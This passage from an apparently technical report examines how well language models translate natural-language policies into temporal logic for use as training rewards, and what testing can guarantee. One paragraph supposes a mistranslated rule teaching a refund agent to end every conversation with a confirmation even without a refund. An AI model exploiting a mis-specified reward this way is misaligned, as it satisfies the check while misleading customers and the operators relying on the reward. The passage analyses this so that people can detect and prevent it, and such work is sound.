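| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B | Logic with spatial relations, for robots | about 15% |
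| Fine-tuned T5 | Temporal logic benchmark | about 2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with a grammar and retrieved examples | LTL, 70 common requirements | 21% |
| The same Qwen system, without examples that overlap the test | LTL, 36 hard requirements | 50% |

The first four rows come from *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and the last two from *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026). The fine-tuned translators do best, but their training sentences may not resemble a company's policies.

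These results look much worse than those of Parac, Ardon and colleagues, whose model nearly always wrote a correct reward machine. But that model's tasks had small vocabularies, and many of the benchmark sentences are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues found that their benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could get all 114 right. Andresel and colleagues note that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean in the same step, in the next step or at any later step. When they accepted plausible alternative readings, the error rate on the hard requirements fell from 50% to 36%.

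Other errors are simply mistakes, and some would seriously distort a reward. One version of Andresel and colleagues' system translated "every message is eventually delivered" as G F delivered. The same mistake with "every refund is later confirmed" would give G F c, which would teach an agent to end every conversation with a confirmation, even when there was no refund.

Asking the model several times doesn't reliably expose such mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' test with signal temporal logic, 37.5% of translations were wrong even when repeated attempts agreed. They therefore built a filter that withholds doubtful formulas. When they set it to let wrong formulas through for at most 10% of all instructions on average, it accepted 35% of translations into signal temporal logic and none into LTL.

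Feedback from a model checker helps a language model correct syntax more than meaning. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) let a model revise its hardware assertions up to three times, and checked that each proof was not vacuous. The checker could prove 43% of assertions with plain prompting and 82% with the whole system. The revisions fixed 59% of syntax failures but fully repaired only 20 of the 101 cases in which the checker had disproved an assertion. Even an assertion that holds for a design may not express what the specification means.

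A company with twenty rules can have people check all of them. The system in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) turns each formula back into plain language so that someone who doesn't know temporal logic can confirm its meaning. People can also judge short traces. Asking a manager whether v-r-r-c is acceptable would reveal that G(r → F c) lets one confirmation cover two refunds. Checking the rules for conflicts can also expose translation errors. In one of Andresel and colleagues' tests, the translator turned "no request shall be granted" into a formula that forbids requests altogether. The checker flagged it because another rule required at least one request.

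### What training on such a reward guarantees

If the labels are correct, the automaton determines without error whether a conversation satisfied the formula. Training makes compliant rollouts more probable but doesn't guarantee them, and the only way to find out how probable they are is to test the model.

If the refund agent completes 3,000 independent test conversations without a violation, the developer can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 0.1%, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 conversations without a violation.

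Further training becomes less effective as the model improves, because violations become rarer. At one violation per 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain one, so the rule affects few updates. Test results also apply only to customers like those in the test. A refund agent that has met only cooperative simulated customers may behave differently when someone tries to talk it into paying early. The Dafny model's average reward was likewise lower on validation tasks (0.539) than on its training tasks (0.752).

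Hardware design allows a stronger guarantee because the model's output is a fixed object. An engineer can run a model checker on the finished circuit, covering every possible input, and discard the design if it fails. Some checks, including Zou and colleagues', cover only a limited number of clock cycles, but a full proof holds for runs of any length. The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so the temporal reward only has to make good designs more frequent. A refund agent produces a new conversation each time, and it may already have paid out the money before the automaton has a complete trace to check.
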